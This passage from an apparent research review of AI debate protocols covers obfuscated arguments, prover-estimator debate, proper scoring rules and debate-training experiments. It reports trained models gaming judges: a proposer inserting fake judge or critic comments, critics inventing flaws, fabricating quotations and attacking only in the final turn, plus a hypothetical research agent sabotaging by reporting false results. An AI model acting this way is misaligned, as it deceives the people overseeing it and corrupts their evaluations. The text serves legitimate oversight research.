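These findings come from a few experts working on a few physics questions, and the team did not report how often the arguments fooled judges. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the team replied that they had not tested this systematically. They added that language models might be better than people at making such arguments. The tactic was less clearly useful in free-text debates, where a dishonest debater had many other ways to cause confusion.

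No experiment with language models seems to have tested this problem directly. Guan and Hou came close in *When Debate Fails* (2026), where they trained models with one to eight billion parameters in a protocol designed to resist obfuscation. The models did not learn to play their roles well, even on ordinary reading questions. Guan and Hou used shallow debates, did not build a set of arguments with hidden flaws and did not measure obfuscation, so their result shows a failure of training rather than a successful attack. Kenton and colleagues found, encouragingly, that debate training on mathematics problems could improve a model's accuracy. But accuracy on final answers does not show what critics do when they know that a solution is wrong and cannot find the error.

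### Which arguments a judge can still trust

Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if random checking would probably expose a false one. The argument must be either small enough to search or robust enough that its conclusion holds unless many of its steps are wrong. In practice, debate arguments may be too large for an unaided person to understand but may still have to be small compared with the computation used in training.

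Debaters limited to polynomial time can establish only conclusions in the complexity class MA. This class contains problems whose answers a judge can check in polynomial time by reading a written proof and making some random choices. The original hope was that debate could reach PSPACE, which computer scientists believe is much larger. Barnes and Christiano think the loss matters in practice. An expert can often be justified in being 90% confident of a view without being able to write, in a reasonable time, an argument that would justify the same confidence in a layperson. They believe many important decisions rest on such knowledge.

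Li and colleagues show how to measure whether an argument is robust enough. Suppose a proposer says most of the 99 papers on a topic support its claim, and counts 66 in favour. If most of the papers do not support the claim, the proposer must have miscounted at least 17 of those 66, so a critic who checks one of the 66 at random will find a miscounted paper about a quarter of the time. But if the proposer counts only 50 in favour, a single miscounted paper is enough to overturn the majority, and the critic may have to check all 50 to find it.

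They measure this fragility with a number, ρ. If the conclusion is false, a critic who picks sub-claims at random with suitable probabilities will pick a false one at least 1/ρ of the time. For a two-thirds majority, ρ is about 4. For an argument that needs every one of its n steps to be true, ρ is n. Over d levels of sub-claims, the chance of picking a false one at every level is at least 1/ρ^d. If each claim rests on a two-thirds majority of 99 papers or other pieces of evidence, an argument with three levels has 970,299 leaves, but one random path has at least about a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false conclusion. The logic tree has ρ = 2 and ten levels, which gives 1 in 1,024 again.

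Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if its only access to human judgement is asking the judge about individual claims. For a tree shaped like the logic example, giving the right verdict 95% of the time takes at least 922 such questions, so even a cleverly designed debate has to check most of the tree.

In their protocol, the critic only has to understand the argument's structure well enough to choose what to check. It can therefore win against a false argument that looks robust without claiming to know which sub-claim is false. But the protocol also rejects any argument whose ρ is too high, including sound ones. Prover-estimator debate asks for probabilities instead of a located flaw, but it also requires stable arguments. According to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), this is because it "cannot distinguish between true and false arguments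 made via unstable decompositions".

### Possible remedies

One reader of Barnes and Christiano's post suggested that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument is of this suspicious kind. The team agreed this was the obvious next step. It should work when the honest debater can explain its suspicion, as in the RSA example. But a physicist who has solved many problems may only be able to say that one approach feels messy and another feels clean. The dishonest debater benefits as long as the judge does not find the argument suspicious, even if every expert can see that something is wrong with it.

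Another reader proposed that both debaters write out their full arguments in advance, in language the judge understands. The honest debater could then quote any contradiction or unsupported sentence, and the opponent would have to point to the text that supports it. The team accepted that this works and said it was close to how they imagined running debates in practice. However, it works only for arguments short enough to write down in full, so debate is again limited to MA.

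A third idea is to test whether the proposer can solve the kind of problem its argument depends on. A post from June 2024, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, explains how this might work for factoring. The proposer has divided the possible factors of a number into many ranges and claims to know that none of them contains a factor. The critic secretly chooses two primes, multiplies them, and asks a fresh copy of the proposer about the ranges for the product. The critic knows the right answers because it chose the primes. If the copy says that a range is empty when it is not, the critic has shown that the proposer claims knowledge it doesn't have.

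This gives the judge a claim of understanding to check when nobody can locate the flaw. It works only if the critic can create problems with known answers and the proposer can't tell them from the real ones. Creating a suitable problem along with its answer is too hard for some puzzles based on cryptographic hash functions, which scramble data in a way that is very hard to reverse. A commenter also noticed that the copy could answer "I don't know". The critic would then have to show that the new problem was about as difficult as the original, so that the copy's ignorance counted against the proposer. The reply conceded that nobody yet knew how to make that argument rigorous.

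One possibility raised in the same discussion is to give the critic more computing time than the proposer and see whether the verdict changes. This suits questions such as "What is the best design for this part?", where more work tends to produce a better answer. It is much less useful for factoring, where a debater can work for a very long time and have nothing to show the judge until it finds a factor.

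## Asking for probabilities instead of a located flaw

A critic that cannot find an error can still estimate how likely each step is to be wrong. The designer can ask for these estimates and score them, ignoring what the critic says it has understood. The judge then no longer has to decide whether to believe "There is an error, but I cannot say where".

### Scoring a debater's probabilities

Barnes and Christiano give the example of a claim that has a 98% chance of being true. An honest debater says 98% and a dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge rewards the debater whose probability was closer to the outcome, the dishonest debater wins whenever the claim is true, which is 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that training debaters to win as often as possible would make them dishonest. They propose a proper scoring rule, under which a debater gets its best expected score by reporting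 the probability it believes.

The logarithmic score is one such rule. A debater who gives a claim probability p scores ln p if the claim is true and ln(1 − p) if it is false. Scores are measured in nats, the natural-logarithm version of bits. A score closer to zero is better.

| | Says 98% | Says 99.99% |
|---|---|---|
| Score if the claim is true (98% of the time) | −0.020 | −0.0001 |
| Score if the claim is false (2% of the time) | −3.912 | −9.210 |
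| Expected score | −0.098 | −0.184 |

The exaggerator gains 0.02 nats in most debates and loses 5.3 nats in one out of fifty. On average the honest report comes out ahead by about 0.086 nats. In general, if the true probability is q, a debater who reports p loses

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

on average, compared with reporting q. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero only when p equals q.

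The debaters have to be trained on the score itself. A fixed reward for the higher score would bring the problem back, because the exaggerator scores higher 98% of the time. The choice of scoring rule also matters. The Brier score, which penalises the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, is also proper, but the same exaggeration worsens it by only 0.0004 on average. The logarithmic score penalises false near-certainty much more heavily, which is important because long arguments consist largely of steps that somebody calls nearly certain.

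Separate probabilities can also misrepresent what a debater knows. Suppose an argument rests on claims A and B, and the honest debater is sure that one of them is false but doesn't know which. If it gives each 50%, it seems to allow a 25% chance that both are true. Barnes and Christiano therefore have debaters answer in sequence, with each answer taking the earlier ones as given. The honest debater can then say that A is 50% likely and that B has no chance of being true if A is, which gives the judge probabilities to score even though the debater can't locate the flaw.

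### How prover-estimator debate works

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* builds a protocol on this idea. A prover replaces the proposer, and an estimator replaces the critic. The estimator's only task is to state probabilities.

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator states the probability that the answer is yes. A program draws yes or no with that probability and pays the prover a small reward if the draw matches its answer.
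2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too low, too high or about right.
3. The prover splits its claim into subclaims that together settle it.
4. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability, taking the earlier ones as given.
5. The program draws "true" or "false" for each subclaim using these probabilities, and works out what the draws imply for the claim. Call the result m, which is 1 for true and 0 for false, and call the estimator's earlier probability p. The prover wins m − p if it said "too low", p − m if it said "too high", and nothing if it said "about right", all multiplied by the round's stake.
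6. The prover picks the subclaim on which it thinks the estimator is most wrong. Steps 2 to 5 repeat for that subclaim, at a higher stake.
7. When the claim is small enough to check, the judge decides whether it is true, and this ruling takes the place of m.

The prover and the estimator play a zero-sum game. In the last round, a copy of the prover that has seen none of the debate supplies the evidence, so the prover cannot adapt its evidence to how the debate has gone.

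In earlier protocols, the critic chose which subclaim to attack and lost if it chose badly. In this one, the prover chooses, and it is rewarded only if it can identify which of the estimator's probabilities are wrong and whether they are too high or too low.

The estimator does not need to locate the error. Suppose the prover defends a false claim with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. The estimator gives the main claim a 0% chance of being true and each subclaim a 90% chance. It states these in sequence, so that if the first nine subclaims hold, the tenth must fail. (Ten independent figures of 90% would imply a 35% chance that the main claim is true, and the check in step 5 would expose the inconsistency.) The prover picks the seventh subclaim and says that 90% is too low. It wins 0.1 of the stake if the subclaim is true, which happens nine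 times in ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false, so its average gain is zero. Saying "too high" would do no better. In an ordinary debate, the critic would have had to name the false subclaim and would have succeeded one time in ten.

In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) compare this to reviewing a program that puts all its logic in one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but even its author may not know where they are. A reviewer who hasn't found a single bug can still give low odds that the function works, and leave the author to supply tests.

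### The stability assumption

An honest prover also needs protection, because an estimator could assign low probabilities to a true argument. The protocol protects the prover only if the argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if an error of at most ε in the estimator's probability for each subclaim leads to an error of at most ρε in the probability implied for the conclusion, however the estimator's errors are correlated. Each error is the distance from 1 if the claim is true, or from 0 if it is false. Li and colleagues use the same ρ to measure fragility.

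Take nine drug trials, all of which found a benefit, and two claims about them:

- "Most of the nine trials found a benefit." At least five trials would have to fail for this to be false, so ρ is 9/5, or 1.8. If the estimator is off by 10 percentage points on every trial, it can be off by at most 18 points on the claim.
- "All nine trials found a benefit." One failure is enough to make this false, so ρ is 9. The same errors of 10 points can add up to 90.

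If the designer sets the limit at 1.8, the first claim meets the assumption and the second does not. The stake in each round is ρ (here 1.8) times the one before, and the last stake is 1. With a single split, the prover's opening reward is therefore 1/1.8², or about 0.31, the first check has a stake of 1/1.8, or about 0.56, and the judge's ruling has a stake of 1.

Suppose the estimator dishonestly says that the claim about most trials has no chance of being true. This denies the prover its 0.31, but the estimator loses more than that whatever it says next. If it tells the truth about the individual trials, its numbers contradict each other and it loses 0.56 at the first check. If it stays consistent, its numbers must imply that at least five trials failed, so it is off by at least 56 points on some trial. The prover picks that trial, and the estimator loses at least 0.56 when the judge rules.

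With the claim about all nine trials, the estimator does gain by lying. It can say that exactly one trial failed and that each is equally likely to be the one. These estimates are consistent and off by only 11 points on any trial, so the estimator loses 0.11 to save 0.31. A sincere estimator would say the same thing about an argument with one hidden error, and the protocol resolves the doubt against the prover.

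A designer could allow for the second claim by raising ρ to 9, but this would greatly reduce the honest prover's expected reward. Over d successive splits, that reward is 1/ρ^(d+1) of the final stake. With nine splits, it is one part in 1,024 if ρ is 2, and about one part in 3.5 billion if ρ is 9.

### What the theorem guarantees

Three researchers who joined the project later found and fixed an error in the main theorem. The corrected version, published in July 2026, makes two promises about average rewards over a large set of questions:

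- **Completeness.** Suppose the prover can correctly answer the question and every subclaim, and its argument is ρ-stable. Then it can expect at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does and however much computation the estimator has.
- **Soundness.** If a prover answers a fraction a of the questions correctly, some estimator can hold its expected reward to about a/ρ^(d+1). This estimator needs only moderately more computation than the prover, and the promise holds even if the prover's arguments are unstable or obfuscated.

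A prover therefore earns more by being right more often. Suppose the two conditions in the first promise each hold for all but a fraction ε of questions. Suppose also that the prover commits to a strategy, the estimator responds to it, and neither can gain more than a tiny amount by changing its play. The prover then gets less than a fraction 5ε of the questions wrong, or less than 5% if ε is 1%.

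The second promise is only that a good estimator exists, not that training will find one. The proof builds the estimator by gradient descent, a method of repeated small corrections, but each correction uses the true answers, so nobody could carry out the procedure on a question whose answer is unknown. The bound on the estimator's size also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in a split, so the prover has to split its claims into only a few parts at a time.

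The estimator must also have access to the prover's knowledge. When a reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked about flaws that only the prover can find, Irving replied that the estimator and prover should be the same model or similar models, as in the 2018 proposal.

Stability matters only for the first promise, so the paper describes it as a condition for usefulness and not for safety. A true argument may lose if it is unstable, but instability does not let a false argument win. One exception is a technique for making arguments stable, in which the prover backs each basic claim with many pieces of evidence and takes a majority vote. This is safe only if the pieces are independent. If nine trials used the same faulty blood test, the majority would be wrong, and the protocol cannot check for this.

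Barnes doubts that the protocol helps much with the problem she and Christiano described. In comments beneath Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, she writes that it does not solve their original examples, where the difficulty was always telling certain honest arguments from obfuscated ones. A judge could already be safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She also objected that the 2025 definition of stability, which required errors to shrink at every level, excluded any proof that needs all its steps. The corrected definition allows such proofs, but the honest prover's expected reward for them can be very small. A proof with 1,024 essential steps, halved ten times, has a ρ of 2 at each split, so the honest prover can expect 1/2,048 of the final stake, which is little better than checking steps at random.

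How much this matters depends on how many true conclusions have a stable argument, and nobody has measured that. Barnes suspects that honest debaters in her experiments could have used more independent lines of evidence. Pfau, of the UK AI Security Institute, suggests testing questions such as "Does this textbook use theorem Y to prove theorem X?", with the textbook's proof visible to the debaters but hidden from the judge. A dishonest debater could offer a correct but unusual proof, and the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural. Pfau says it is unclear what independent evidence that one proof is more natural would look like.

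### Writing out the whole argument

Doubly-efficient debate, the earlier protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, avoids obfuscation by requiring one debater to write out its entire argument in steps that a person could judge. The other debater names a step that it says is wrong, and the judge checks that step. This second debater must locate the flaw, but it can always do so by working through the text.

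If the argument takes T steps, the honest debater needs at most on the order of T log T steps, and the number of human judgements stays constant however large T is. For example, a developer training a model to draft contracts would show a human rater the same small number of sentences for a long contract as for a short one. The method also works when human judgement is inconsistent. The first debater then predicts the probability that a person would say yes at each step, and the second names a step where this prediction is wrong. The judge tests the prediction at that step by asking for several human answers.

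The drawback is the length of the text. If a model solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and each step takes another 1,000 to explain to a person, the full argument has a million steps. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers a shortcut in which the first debater writes only its own 1,000 steps, the critic picks one, and the first debater explains just that one. This takes 2,000 steps, but the critic has to know which of the original steps is wrong before seeing it explained, so obfuscation becomes possible again.

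| | Doubly-efficient debate | Prover-estimator debate |
|---|---|---|
| Problem it addresses | An honest debater with limited computation faces a stronger opponent | An honest debater cannot locate the flaw in an argument too long to write out |
| What the critic must do | Name a wrong step | State probabilities that the prover cannot improve on |
| True arguments that fail | Those too long to write out | Those that are not stable |

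Some designers may not need the opponent. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) presents doubly-efficient protocols with a single prover for computations that use an outside source of answers, such as human judgement.

### An attempt with language models

Guan and Hou trained language models to play the prover and the estimator. Their questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that often run to several thousand words. Each debate began with a claim that an answer was correct and ended when the prover had reduced that claim to a simple subclaim. Larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human judge. They checked each final subclaim several times, and the majority result decided the outcome.

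Both players started as copies of the same Llama model. After every round of debates, Guan and Hou adjusted the estimator to lower its Brier score against the larger models' labels. After every fifth round, they updated the prover by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for finding subclaims the estimator had misjudged and for splits that led to correct final answers. They also penalized the prover for drifting far from the original model.

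Neither player learned much, and larger versions did no better. The estimator's accuracy hovered around 60% with no upward trend. In a sample debate, its probabilities stayed close to 50% even though it could see the passage. The prover's reward was mostly negative or near zero, and its behaviour barely changed. Its subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to settle.

Guan and Hou attribute this to incoherent subclaims, which are hard to label. The labels were therefore noisy, the estimator learned little from them, and the prover had no reliable mistakes to exploit. They conclude that the problem is structural and not a matter of scale. Their experiment cannot establish that, because the models were small and a run of 100 rounds gave the prover only about 20 updates, too few to expect much change. They also departed from the theory by training the estimator on labels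 for intermediate subclaims, which the original protocol never supplies. The result does show that good incentives are not enough if the players cannot yet split a claim sensibly or assign it a meaningful probability. Guan and Hou recommend making the labels reliable and training the estimator separately before it competes with the prover.

### What a safety case would need

Developers may want to base a safety case on this approach. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The case has four main claims: training has brought the agent close to the best possible play in the debate game, an agent that plays this well rarely gives wrong answers, continued training keeps the error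 rate low during deployment, and the setting can tolerate the remaining errors.

The second claim depends on ruling out obfuscated arguments. Buhl and colleagues imagine a vast computation, M, that follows every possible argument and counterargument to its end and consults a simulated human judge on each. They assume that M would mostly reach true conclusions. M is too large to run, so a debate follows a single path through it as a substitute for the whole. If obfuscated arguments win debates, the debate would miss a hidden error that M would reach, and success in debate would no longer be evidence that the agent is honest.

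The sketch relies on prover-estimator debate to close this gap, so it also has to assume stability. Buhl and colleagues did not know how to support that assumption and left its evidence box blank. They expect the protocol to return no answer to an unstable question, so a failure of stability would make the agent less useful but not dangerous. If most research questions were unstable, the agent would seldom answer.

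They also point out that prover-estimator debate has no cross-examination, so a prover could switch the meaning of a word between subclaims, as the dishonest physics debater did with "the iceberg". A judge who sees only the last subclaim would not notice the switch. They hope that later protocols will combine prover-estimator debate with cross-examination, and say that the overall argument is not strong with current techniques.

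### Probabilities that no outcome scores

A scoring rule affects only the probabilities that are later tested against an outcome. In prover-estimator debate, the judge rules on one small claim at the end of one path, and the estimator's other probabilities count only through what they jointly imply. An estimator that has found no error can still assign a probability near zero to step four of an argument, which amounts to falsely claiming a flaw there. If the prover has good reason to think step four is sound, it will pick that step and the estimator will receive a large penalty. But if the prover is equally misled, or expects to gain more by picking another step, the estimator will not be penalized for that probability.

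The probabilities are also scored against a judge's ruling, which may differ from the truth. If judges accept a certain kind of false claim 90% of the time, a debater gets its best expected score by answering 90%, even if it assigns the claim a much lower probability of being true. Another reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what would happen if people always rated gloomy-sounding claims as improbable. The prover writes the subclaims and chooses among them, so it could steer the debate towards claims that this bias affects. Irving agreed that systematic bias is a serious problem and said that it could make even M unsafe.

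A debater's statements about itself are the hardest to score. Settling whether a proof is correct is enough to score "I am 95% sure that the proof is correct", but not "I am 95% sure that I followed the proof", because the debater may have misread a correct proof or followed a flawed one closely. To score the second statement, a designer would first have to choose an observable event to stand for having followed the proof, such as answering questions about its steps correctly.

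## How rules and rewards change the rate of false claims

Most debate experiments reward debaters based only on the judge's verdict and don't score their claims about what they have understood. Training therefore favours claims that win verdicts, whether they are true or false. How often a false claim wins depends on the designer's choices: what the critic is rewarded for, what the debaters are told, who picks the sides, who speaks last, how many turns there are, how long a turn can be and how strong the judge is.

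No experiment seems to have directly counted false claims of understanding. Researchers have instead recorded how often judges reject correct answers, how often critics concede, and what flaws critics invent. These are only proxies, since a judge may reject a correct answer because of a critic's honest mistake, and a critic that concedes less often may have become better at finding errors.

### The Google DeepMind experiment

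The most detailed evidence comes from the 2026 mathematics debates of Kenton and colleagues. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to debate problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was not updated during training. When it tried to solve the problems itself, it got about two-thirds right. The debaters' model started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

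The team compared three ways of rewarding the proposer, and measured its accuracy on problems it had not trained on:

| Source of the proposer's reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge, with no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, after reading a critique | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's opinion and training on the truth. The gain is only two percentage points and is based on four training runs with a critic and three without. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak was really higher, but warn that this is overconfident because several attempts at one problem are not independent evidence.

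The difference after the peak matters more, because without a critic the judge's rewards kept rising while the proposer's accuracy fell. This is judge hacking, or winning by exploiting the judge's weaknesses instead of by being right. The proposer learned to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

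Some of these comments claimed understanding on someone else's behalf. One problem was to count the orders in which a secretary might type the letters left in a pile after lunch. The proposer answered 128 and added, "The logic is sound. Bob can't find flaws." Bob is the critic's name in the prompts, but this run had no critic. The judge accepted 128, though the correct answer is 704. The proposer had ignored the different times at which the last letter could arrive.

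The proposer did not develop this habit when a real critic was present, and its accuracy levelled off instead of falling, but the critic developed habits of its own.

### What the critic is paid for

The critic earned reward only from votes against the proposer, so it earned nothing if it confirmed a correct solution and the judge agreed. If it invented a flaw, it earned 0.125 when one vote in eight went against the proposer, and it received no extra penalty when the accusation failed.

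The critic often conceded that a solution was correct early in training, but rarely did so later. Better detection of real errors cannot explain the whole drop, because the proposer was improving too. At the proposer's peak, about three in four solutions were correct, so an honest critic that could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones would have confirmed most of them.

By default, Kenton and colleagues prompted the critic to act as an "Honest Broker" whose first duty was to the truth. If the solution was correct, the critic was to say that it had reviewed the solution and found no material flaws. Under an alternative prompt, the critic was to present the strongest evidence against the solution. After training, critics behaved the same way with either prompt. They pointed out steps that the proposer really had skipped, and they quibbled about the wording of problems, such as whether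 a number had to be real or could be complex. The quibbles sometimes won a few votes but seldom a majority.

Two of the published critiques show that the wording of a flaw claim reveals little about whether the flaw is real. In one, the proposer had found the minimum of an expression by using a value that its variables could never produce, and the critic correctly said so. In the other, the proposer had solved a logarithm problem completely, but the critic wrongly accused it of contradicting itself over a special case. Both critiques use the phrase "the single, outcome-changing error", which was copied from the prompt. The judge told the correct critique from the false one only by working through the algebra.

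The alternative prompt also told the critic that if it could not find an error, it should name the part of the solution that most needed the judge's attention. It was not to suggest that the solution was right, since it might have missed something. This lets the critic respond honestly instead of falsely claiming a flaw, but a critic can also use it to waste the judge's time. In one debate, the critic asked the judge to look carefully at a derivative that was correct. Kenton and colleagues call this a vague bluff, although the critic never said that the derivative was wrong.

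Would it help to pay the critic for being right? The team tested this by freezing the proposer and training critics on true labels, in two ways:

- One critic earned a reward when its own verdict on the solution was correct. It learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones reasonably well.
- The other earned a reward when it brought the judge to the correct verdict. It improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was too erratic to learn from or too stubborn to persuade.

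So the model could learn to recognise a correct solution, but the ordinary debate reward gave it no incentive to report one. This doesn't prove that the critic in the main experiment recognised that its objections were false, because that critic was trained differently. A developer also can't just adopt the first reward, because it depends on knowing the true answer, and debate is meant for questions where nobody knows it.

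Other reward schemes leave the same gap. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes rewarding debaters according to the judge's confidence. If the judge is 75% confident in answer A, the debater defending it gets a small reward and the opponent gets a small penalty. The designers also ask debaters to support factual claims with evidence, such as a scientific paper or code that the judge can run. This should discourage invented facts, but a debater has no paper to cite for "I have followed this proof" or "I do not understand your question".

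### What instructions can change

Models also stopped following instructions to be dishonest when those instructions conflicted with the reward. Kenton and colleagues told some proposers to give convincing but wrong answers. At first the proposers obeyed, sometimes clumsily. One wrote, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer." As training continued, they ignored the instruction and solved the problems, reaching about the same peak accuracy as proposers with the normal prompt. According to the team, solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a mistake.

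The result was different for a critic told to lead a weakened judge to the wrong verdict. Early on, it missed blatant errors and conceded that bad mathematics was correct, which lost it votes. Later it invented arithmetic errors and other flaws, and the judge believed it. Training did not remove this behaviour, because lying about correct solutions was rewarded. A designer should therefore expect a model to follow an instruction only as long as training rewards it for doing so.

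If a rule such as "do not pretend to misunderstand" appears only in the prompt, and the judge keeps rewarding evasive answers, training will probably teach the debater to ignore the rule. Instructions matter more in experiments without training, where no reward counteracts them.

### Assigned sides and bans on conceding

A judge can still reach the right verdict when one debater has to defend the wrong answer. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained models to argue for assigned answers to reading questions, and half of the time the assigned answer was wrong. Judges answered more accurately when the debaters had received this training. Training a single consultant to persuade the judge did not improve accuracy. However, the more accurate verdicts do not show that the debaters made fewer false claims.

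*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring the effect on what debaters write. Four models argued about contested questions, sometimes for the position they had taken beforehand and sometimes against it. All four were more persuasive when defending their own position. But when GPT-5 compared single arguments by the same model, without being told which side the model had favoured, it tended to rate the arguments against the model's own position as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also cited more evidence and attacked the opponent more.

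This suggests that assigning sides may increase the number of flaw claims and make them read better. We can't tell whether the claims were false, because the questions had no agreed answers. The advantage of sincere debaters is also uncertain. When the same question came up in several simultaneous debates, the judge chose the same side about 85% of the time, whoever was arguing. Carro and colleagues infer that the judge's own opinions strongly influenced its choices. If those opinions resembled the debaters', a model defending its own position would also have been arguing for what the judge already thought.

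Many experimenters also forbid concessions. In a 2026 study of debate protocols, the research group Arcadia Alignment told its critics to argue that every solution was wrong and added, "You are forbidden from conceding." Two of the resulting critiques show how this order affects claims to have found a flaw.

In the first example, a program used an incorrect formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network. One critic tried several small cases and concluded that the formula fitted all of them, but still insisted that it must fail somewhere. After reading this critique, the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. A second critic considered a star with two arms, each one step long, and said that the true average was 4 while the formula gave 6. The judge's estimate then dropped to zero. The true average is 5, because it takes one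 step to reach the end of the first arm and then four on average to reach the end of the other. The second critic's case therefore does refute the formula, although the critic calculated the average wrongly. The first critic had tried the same star, but miscalculated its average as 6 and recorded a match.

In the second example, a critic wrote the heading "Concrete failing case", worked through a calculation under it, and found that the program gave the right answer. It then suggested that some other case might fail. This program was also wrong, so the critic's verdict was correct even though its claim to have a failing case was false.

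Allowing critics to concede would help little if the reward stayed the same. Google DeepMind's critics were free to concede, and their default prompt told them to confirm correct solutions, yet training taught them to allege errors. Although a proposer–critic debate does not formally assign sides, a critic rewarded only for rejections is in effect assigned to argue against the solution. Allowing draws may not solve the problem either. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, debate with draws did no better than having no critic.

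### Who speaks last

A false claim is safest in the final turn, when the opponent can no longer answer it. Carro and colleagues compared debates in which both sides wrote at the same time with debates in which the second speaker had already read the first speaker's latest argument. In the second format, the judge favoured the second speaker in all but one of the pairings of models, by far more than chance would explain. The second speaker had both read the opponent's latest argument and had the last word, so this experiment cannot separate the effects of these two advantages.

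Another team trained debaters at about the same time as Google DeepMind, and Kenton and colleagues compare that experiment with their own. The debaters were copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the judge was a weaker Llama model with 8 billion. The critic had the last word in both versions of the debate. In the short version, it replied once to the proposal. In the long version, the proposer could rebut the critique before the critic spoke again.

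As training went on, the judge rejected a growing number of correct proposals. The increase was sharpest in the long version with the weaker judge, whose verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps. The team read the transcripts and found that the critic had learned to condemn every proposal in harsh, emotional language. In the long debates, it first agreed that the proposal looked correct, then called it incorrect in its final turn.

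The critic's pattern of agreeing first and attacking when no reply is possible is the clearest case of training producing something like a false concession. A single reversal could be an honest change of mind, but a critic that does this regularly is following a tactic, so a judge should not treat an early "I agree" as settled. The results come from a single random seed, and another run might have gone differently. With a judge as strong as the debaters, wrongful rejections still increased, though more slowly.

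### How many rounds

Extra rounds have helped most when the proposer could use them to answer the critic. Kenton and colleagues added a rebuttal and found no benefit with their standard judge, which already judged adequately without one. With a weakened judge, the rebuttal made the verdicts more reliable and raised the proposer's accuracy almost to the level reached with the standard judge and no rebuttal. The judge also paid more attention to the mathematics. But the proposer used the rebuttal to write in capitals and accuse the critic, so the extra round added false or exaggerated claims as well as a chance to refute them.

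Arcadia Alignment studied debate rounds without training any models. For each question, its researchers drew 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which cost about $500 in model use. They then calculated what would happen if each debater picked its most successful response from a small random sample. This method, called best-of-N, imitates the pressure of training, though it can't produce tactics the original model would almost never try.

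The main debater was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the 28 questions covered programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. Without a critic, choosing the solutions the judge rated highest made the programming answers less accurate. Adding a critique removed this effect, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming and the puzzles. On formal proofs, the rebuttal made the proposer win more often but be right less often.

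Choosing the most damaging critique instead of an ordinary one made no clear difference to the proposer's accuracy, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit from stronger critics. Part of the explanation, according to a follow-up comment on the study, is that averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques gave most of the benefit. Searching for the harshest critique added little, except in programming debates with a rebuttal. If that holds more widely, a designer could average the judge's scores over several critiques, without rewarding the critic for lowering the score as much as possible.

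More rounds also give a debater more chances to damage its own credibility. The critics in this study wrote without reasoning privately first, and they often raised two or three supposed flaws, realising that each was harmless, before they found a real one. By then, according to Arcadia Alignment, the judge distrusted the critic. Letting critics think before they write should reduce these hasty false claims.

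### Word limits

In a post about their debate experiment at Google DeepMind, Kenton and colleagues report that the critic had no length limit in preliminary runs. Its critiques grew longer, and the judge favoured long critiques. The critic was soon winning almost every debate, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed.

The team then limited critiques and rebuttals to 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs and reduced the reward for every word over the limit. They did not limit private reasoning. The proposer reached similar accuracy under all three limits. At 150 words, the critic began using bold type and more forceful language and sometimes dominated the debate, but accuracy stayed stable. Kenton and colleagues believe that without a restriction like this, hacking the judge is probably the default result of debate training.

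A word limit reduces how much a critic can claim but doesn't make the claims more accurate. It may even favour false claims, because a critic can write "the proposer misread the question" in five words but may need three hundred to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues accept that their limits could stop a critic from explaining a real mistake. In the OpenAI physics debates, short turns also made honest debaters' statements ambiguous.

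### The strength of the judge

The most obvious fabrications appeared when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge. They turned off its private reasoning and limited its answers to fewer than fifty words, so it could rarely solve a problem itself. The weakened judge was easily swayed, and the critic relied mainly on what they call "audacious bluffs". It made up quotations from the proposer's solution and falsely accused the proposer of misreading the question. When its objections were valid, they were mostly about copying mistakes.

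Of the behaviors in the experiment, these inventions most resemble false comprehension claims. They are also among the easiest to check, since the judge had the question and the full solution and could have looked for the quoted words. The judge's ability to check a claim deters lying only if the judge uses it. Elasky and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from debates without training. They concluded that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treats its opinion as something to verify.

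A side experiment by Kenton and colleagues suggests why bluffing spreads so easily. When they trained on only a fifth of the problems, the proposer without a critic learned to exploit the judge faster, and this skill carried over to new problems better than its mathematics did. They argue that a judge's weaknesses are much the same from one question to the next, whereas each problem needs its own mathematics. The same should be true for a critic, which has to find each real error separately but can reuse a bluff that works.

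Bluffing is less likely to work against a stronger judge, but debaters still have an incentive to try it. The standard judge rejected the invented objection to the logarithm problem, yet the critic facing that judge still stopped conceding. Designers who upgrade the judge should also expect the debaters to improve, so the gap in ability between judge and debaters is what matters.

### Does it matter if the critic lies?

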